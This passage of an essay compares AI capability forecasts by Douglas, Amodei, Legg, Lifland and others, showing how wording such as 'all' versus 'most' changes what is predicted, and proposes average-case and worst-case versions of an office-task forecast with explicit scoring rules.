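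### "All", "almost all" and "most"

The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* contains many forecasts that sound alike but differ in how much failure they allow. The table compares four of them with two from 2026. Sholto Douglas and Dario Amodei work at Anthropic, Andrew Critch is an AI researcher, Nikola Jurkovic is a forecaster, and Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division. The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

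| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | When | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Automate any white-collar job | 2027–2028 | No job |
| Amodei | Beat almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2 to 3 years from 2025 | A small, unstated share of tasks |
| Jurkovic | Beat humans at over 95% of intellectual labour | End of 2029 (median) | Up to 5% of the work |
| Critch | Replace humans, for less money, in most jobs, weighted by power | 75% by end of 2028 | Nearly half of jobs, by weight |
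| Suleyman | Reach human level on most, if not all, professional tasks | 12 to 18 months from February 2026 | Anything from none to nearly half |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | A small, unstated share of tasks |

Douglas expects the stricter milestone earlier than Jurkovic expects the looser one, so they disagree by more than the gap between their dates. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the hardest of 1,000 kinds of task reached the required success rate 1.6 or 3.2 years after 95% of kinds had. Someone who shared Jurkovic's views on progress would not expect AI to handle every kind of task until well after 2029.

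A weaker claim can still fail. One forecaster in the review expected Manus, an AI agent, to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, and Taylor marked this false. David Patterson saw "zero chance" that AI wouldn't be able to do every job by the end of 2026, a forecast that will be wrong if there is even one job AI can't do by then.

Suleyman's phrase "most, if not all" covers two very different forecasts. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as using "if not all" only for human-level performance, then saying that AI would fully automate "most of those tasks". Fortune (2026) presented the forecast as one about law and business graduates being "out of luck", although a lawyer can lose most of her tasks to AI and still have a job.

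A single forecast can also use several standards. The summary of *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a *superhuman coder* as an AI that can do "any coding tasks" that the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The formal definition requires it to do such tasks 30 times as fast "on average". To estimate when such an AI will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic ask when AI will succeed 80% of the time on sufficiently long tasks.

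Lifland and Jurkovic thought a success rate somewhat below 50% would be enough if AI's abilities were spread as evenly as those of a company's human engineers. They thought today's models might need over 90% because their abilities are much more uneven. They settled on 80% because they expected a superhuman coder to be more even than today's models. In effect, they used a high average to make up for not knowing the worst case. That is sensible, but it requires a guess about how uneven future models will be. Lifland's 80% interval for the necessary time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

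The forecasters have since defined their milestone by a company's choice instead of using "any" or "on average". In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast an *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Failure on one indispensable task could change the company's decision, though a few failures on minor tasks wouldn't. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to this milestone, and they began using engineers' measured speed-up and AI companies' revenue as well.

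Lifland and colleagues still word their November forecast in two ways, as AI that can automate "all white-collar work" in one place and as AI that is better than top experts at "virtually all tasks" in another. The 35% to 65% odds are easier to defend for the second wording, because a single office task that AI could not automate would refute the first. The odds also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the forecast, thezvi complains that people discussing timelines often mean different milestones.

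Expecting high average performance is consistent with betting against a broader claim. Anthropic has predicted that by early 2027 AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and be able to navigate "all interfaces" available to a human doing digital work. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. It also expects that by then AI will succeed more often than not at research-engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day.

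In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 40% chance that AI would outperform most human mathematicians in *all* research areas by the end of 2028. A single niche area where it couldn't would make the answer NO. They gave an 85% chance that AI would produce one number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by the end of 2029. The extra year explains some of the difference, but most mathematicians never meet the *Annals* standard, so the requirement to cover all areas probably accounts for much of the lower figure.

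### Legg's Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a milestone called *Minimal AGI* that includes a search for failures. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

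Legg would test for Minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first have to pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams of people would then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it would qualify only if they found none. He described much the same procedure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. This is a worst-case test, although the definition sounds like one about typical performance. It resembles Chollet's criterion with a time limit.

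Passing wouldn't prove that a system had no weak points, but it would be much stronger evidence than a long streak of successes on random tasks. However, because the searchers have full access, they might find strange strings of text that break the system but that no office worker would ever type. Ren and Khoja allow for this in a forecast about AI making up facts. It can still resolve YES if experts can provoke errors with specially crafted input, as long as most everyday users can't.

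The Decoder reports that Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. If the system must have passed the test by then, it has to exist some months earlier, because the search alone takes that long.

A system could meet the November definition from Lifland and colleagues, which requires beating top experts at "virtually all tasks", and still fail Legg's test, which sounds far easier because it only requires doing what most people can do. The November definition allows some exceptions, but a system fails Legg's test if searchers find even one such task it can't do, such as reliably copying footnotes.

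### Two questions that should have had similar answers

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts show how much the wording of a question about all human work can change people's answers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and randomly assigned each one of two questions. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other group estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The gap was larger in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, at 77 years.

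Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) cites a gap of over seventy years between the two dates as evidence that most disputes about AGI timelines are about definitions. But these two definitions are nearly equivalent, so the gap looks more like an effect of how people thought about the question.

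The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered several particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind. People asked about "every task" may have pictured a typical task. If so, their earlier date is closer to a forecast of average performance, despite the question's wording.

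The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the ambiguity persists in newer surveys. The wording on Metaculus, a forecasting site that carried the AI Digest questions, is "every cognitive task". In Epoch AI's account it is "every task", which seems to include robotics. Someone who thinks AI will do all desk work years before it can repair a roof would give very different dates for the two wordings. The 2030 median also can't be compared directly with the researchers' 2047, because the newsletter's readers are a different group.

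### Rewriting the ten-minute forecast

A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by settling six things in advance. The table lists them for two versions of Ngo's forecast, with a new deadline at the end of 2028 and thresholds chosen for illustration.

| | Average-case version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 1,000 computer tasks from records of office workers' days, each taking about ten minutes | Any computer task that at least eight of ten randomly chosen office workers can do in ten minutes |
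| Weighting | By how often each task comes up | None, since one failure is enough |
| Standard | An experienced worker would accept the result without editing it | The same |
| Attempts allowed | One per task | 20 per task, of which 15 must succeed |
| Human comparison | Office workers do the same tasks, and judges don't know whose work they are marking | The same, and a failure counts only if the workers succeed more often than the AI |
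| Who may propose counterexamples | Nobody, because the tasks are a random sample | Anyone, for 30 days, with free use of the system |

The average-case forecast is that by the end of 2028 a publicly available AI system will do acceptable work on at least 95% of the sampled tasks, and do at least as well as the office workers. The worst-case forecast is that by the same date nobody will be able to find an eligible task on which such a system both succeeds fewer than 15 times in 20 and does worse than the workers.

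Both versions replace Ngo's "any human" with ordinary office workers, so the example of the President's location no longer applies. Both should also adopt two rules from the OSWorld market. The system can't submit several answers and have the marker pick the best, and its computing power can't cost more than a person's wages for the task.

In the average-case version, 1,000 tasks are enough to measure a success rate near 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. The forecaster should say beforehand how the forecast will be scored if the result falls inside that margin.

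The worst-case version needs a second round of attempts. Suppose people propose 1,000 tasks and the system's true success rate is 95% on each. It would still have a 28% chance of scoring below 15 out of 20 on at least one task through bad luck. If a task counts as a counterexample only when the system also scores below 15 in a second set of 20 attempts, the chance of any false counterexample drops to about one in 9,000.

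With the deadline moved back to the end of 2025, the average-case version would almost certainly have failed at a 95% threshold. The MIT study's curve puts leading models' success rate at about 77% on ten-minute written tasks, which are easier for AI than tasks that require reading a screen. At a 50% threshold, the average-case version might well have come true, depending on how much of the sample involved working through a screen. Lowering the threshold would have done little to help the worst-case version, because a task that a model fails on every attempt is a counterexample at any threshold above zero.
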